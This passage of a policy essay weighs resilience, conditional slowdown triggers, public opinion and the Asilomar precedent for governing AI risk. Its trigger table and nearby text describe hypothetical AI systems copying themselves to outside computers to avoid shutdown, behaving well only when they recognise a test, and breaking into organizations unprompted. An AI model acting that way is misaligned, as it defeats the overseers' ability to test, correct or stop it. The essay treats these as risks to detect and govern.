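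By September 2026, Cowen was challenging people worried about AI safety to make predictions that investors could act on. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answered that such people had mostly given him optimistic advice, such as to buy shares in Nvidia, and that it had paid off. This suggests that they foresaw how fast AI would grow, but it is little evidence of whether they are right to fear it.

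### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor offer governments another way to act without agreeing on a probability. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they argued for resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary restrictions.

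Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, or bypasses the normal process of making law. Rules about which models a company may release can do all three. They don't rule such measures out, but they want a stronger justification for them, especially when less restrictive ones are available.

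Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that restrictions would last. Controls on nuclear weapons have required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and they work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The methods for building AI are widely known, and the two say that models anyone can download are only months behind the best. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would have to license models and might end up controlling what researchers can publish. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. It later dropped most of those rules, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

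Resilience measures protect the targets of an attack instead. For example, companies pay outsiders to report security flaws, which the companies then repair. Programs that find such flaws automatically have outperformed people for years. Anyone can download them for free, but they are used mainly by defenders, who have better access to their own systems. Governments can also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders, which makes biological attacks harder whether or not the attacker uses AI.

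Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early internet was a painful precedent, because for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They expect AI to put hospitals, schools and power grids at real risk, and accept that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. They also concede that resilience requires many agencies to work together, which the US government does badly.

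The main difficulty with relying on resilience is that people usually build it by suffering attacks and learning from them. That worked for computer worms because they didn't threaten human survival. An engineered pandemic could kill millions before anyone had a vaccine, and a permanent loss of human control would leave no later chance to improve the defenses. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly concerns people who misuse AI. Its proposals would help less against a system that acts against its own developers, and keeping such a system from the public would not prevent it from doing so either.

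Preparation can fail when it targets the wrong threat. Mengesha and colleagues point out that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans didn't anticipate a virus that spread through people without symptoms. In their pilot, they judged that governments could rarely respond to an AI crisis in time without specific preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a single gap could ruin the response. Existing institutions coped better in the cyberattack and biological scenarios, where Narayanan and Kapoor's case is also more convincing.

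A government can pursue both resilience and a slowdown. Even if restrictions can gain only a few months, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, that time can be used to repair software and expand DNA screening.

### Restraint that begins when evidence appears

A conditional commitment fixes in advance what evidence would start a slowdown, who would check it and what developers would then have to do. People who disagree about the risk can accept the same commitment, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% expects the slowdown never to start, while someone who puts it at 30% expects the slowdown to start when it is needed. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for keeping such choices open, assumes that AI might transform society within ten years in ways nobody can yet predict. It argues that governments should therefore build the institutions they would need, before they know which dangers are real.

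Good triggers are things that outsiders can observe before a catastrophe. These are some candidates:

| Observation | Restraint it could start | How waiting for it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| In an independent test, a model copies itself to outside computers and avoids shutdown | No training of more capable models until developers can prevent this | The model recognizes the test and behaves well |
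| AI does most of the work of designing its successor | Companies may use only older models for AI research | Companies define "most" to suit themselves |
| In a safe trial, untrained people use a model to complete key steps in making a pathogen | No public release, and stricter DNA screening | The trial takes months, and others release a similar model first |
| AI agents break into a real organization without instructions to do so | No use of those agents until outsiders find the cause | The harm has already begun |

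If governments had agreed on the last of these conditions before July 2026, the attack on Hugging Face would have met it. Without an agreement, each company decided for itself how much to change.

Several leading developers have already made voluntary commitments of this form. But Mengesha and colleagues warn that the thresholds differ between developers, that outsiders can't reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one, and that competition tends to undermine voluntary restraint. They cite climate negotiations, in which disagreement over where thresholds lie, or whether countries have crossed them, can block joint action.

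The response can also be too slow. If the hazard is 1% a month and a government takes six months to agree that a trigger has been met, the delay alone carries a risk of nearly 6%. Officials need to know beforehand who would detect the event and who could legally order a shutdown. If the model had copied itself to rented computers, for example, officials would need the power to make the owner switch them off. A pause that depends on other countries also needs a shared condition and inspections, as Fudan University notes in its description of a proposal for laboratories to stop together.

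For dangers that might give no warning, a government could make restraint the default once AI reaches a particular level of capability, unless developers have shown by then that their safety methods work. This avoids waiting for an accident, but it has a larger downside if the risk is really 0.1%, since developers might struggle to prove that even a safe system is safe.

### Who should decide

A slowdown would harm people who never chose it, such as patients waiting for treatment. Continuing at full speed would expose people to a risk of dying in a catastrophe, which they haven't agreed to either. The public's consent therefore matters for both policies.

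Recent polls show that many Americans would welcome a slower pace. In late September 2026, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast. About eight in ten adults considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

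The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports another poll from that month, in which 55% said slowing AI down would be good, 13% said it would be bad, and the rest weren't sure or didn't answer. Safe development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries to 73%, while 23% put staying ahead first. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

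In an October poll, 33% of respondents saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, but 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs and 73% that it would hack secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Half said AI was good for them personally. A slowdown aimed at preventing extinction might do little for jobs in the long run, so these answers don't show support for every kind of slowdown.

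None of the reported poll questions included a trade-off for slowing down. Support might fall if people had to accept lower incomes or later cures, and the first two polls followed weeks of alarming news, which may have raised support. Election results are even weaker evidence of what the public wants, because people vote on many issues besides AI. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) reports that Democrats won the US midterm elections in November and that investors sold AI shares in response.

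The polls can show that a slowdown wouldn't defy public opinion, but not how dangerous AI is. Experts know more about that, but their expertise gives them no special authority to decide how many delayed cures a safer future is worth. Elected officials can keep the two questions separate by asking experts for the risk with and without a slowdown, publishing the whole range of answers with the reasons, and deciding for themselves how much risk to accept. Britain divides decisions about interest rates in a similar way. The government sets an inflation target, and experts at the Bank of England choose the rate they think will meet it.

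For AI, a legislature could write the triggers into law and leave independent assessors to judge whether a model has met them. If the restraint expired after a year unless the legislature renewed it, officials would have to justify its costs in public again, using whatever the assessors had learned.

### Restraint without a number at Asilomar

Biologists once agreed to hold back a new technology without estimating the probability of disaster. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine DNA from a virus that causes tumors in rodents with DNA that could enter a common gut bacterium. Colleagues worried that bacteria carrying the virus's DNA might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment.

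In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the kinds of experiment that worried them most. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the moratorium with precautions that depended on how dangerous an experiment seemed. Low-risk work needed only ordinary laboratory practice. Riskier work required sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated.

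The Asilomar biologists didn't need a probability estimate because they agreed on which experiments seemed worst and lost little by waiting. Their moratorium lasted about seven months, covered only some experiments, and affected a small field that relied on public money. An AI slowdown would affect some of the world's most valuable companies, and its supporters and opponents disagree about whether waiting would help. Asilomar is a better precedent for matching precautions to the danger of each system than for stopping a whole industry.

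Critics complained that the scientists at Asilomar had set the rules for their own work and left out questions such as biological weapons. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a laboratory for the riskier experiments, imposed its own moratorium. It appointed eight residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA, to hear from scientists on both sides. After months of hearings they unanimously recommended allowing the research under stricter safeguards than the national rules required, and in February 1977 the council made those safeguards law.
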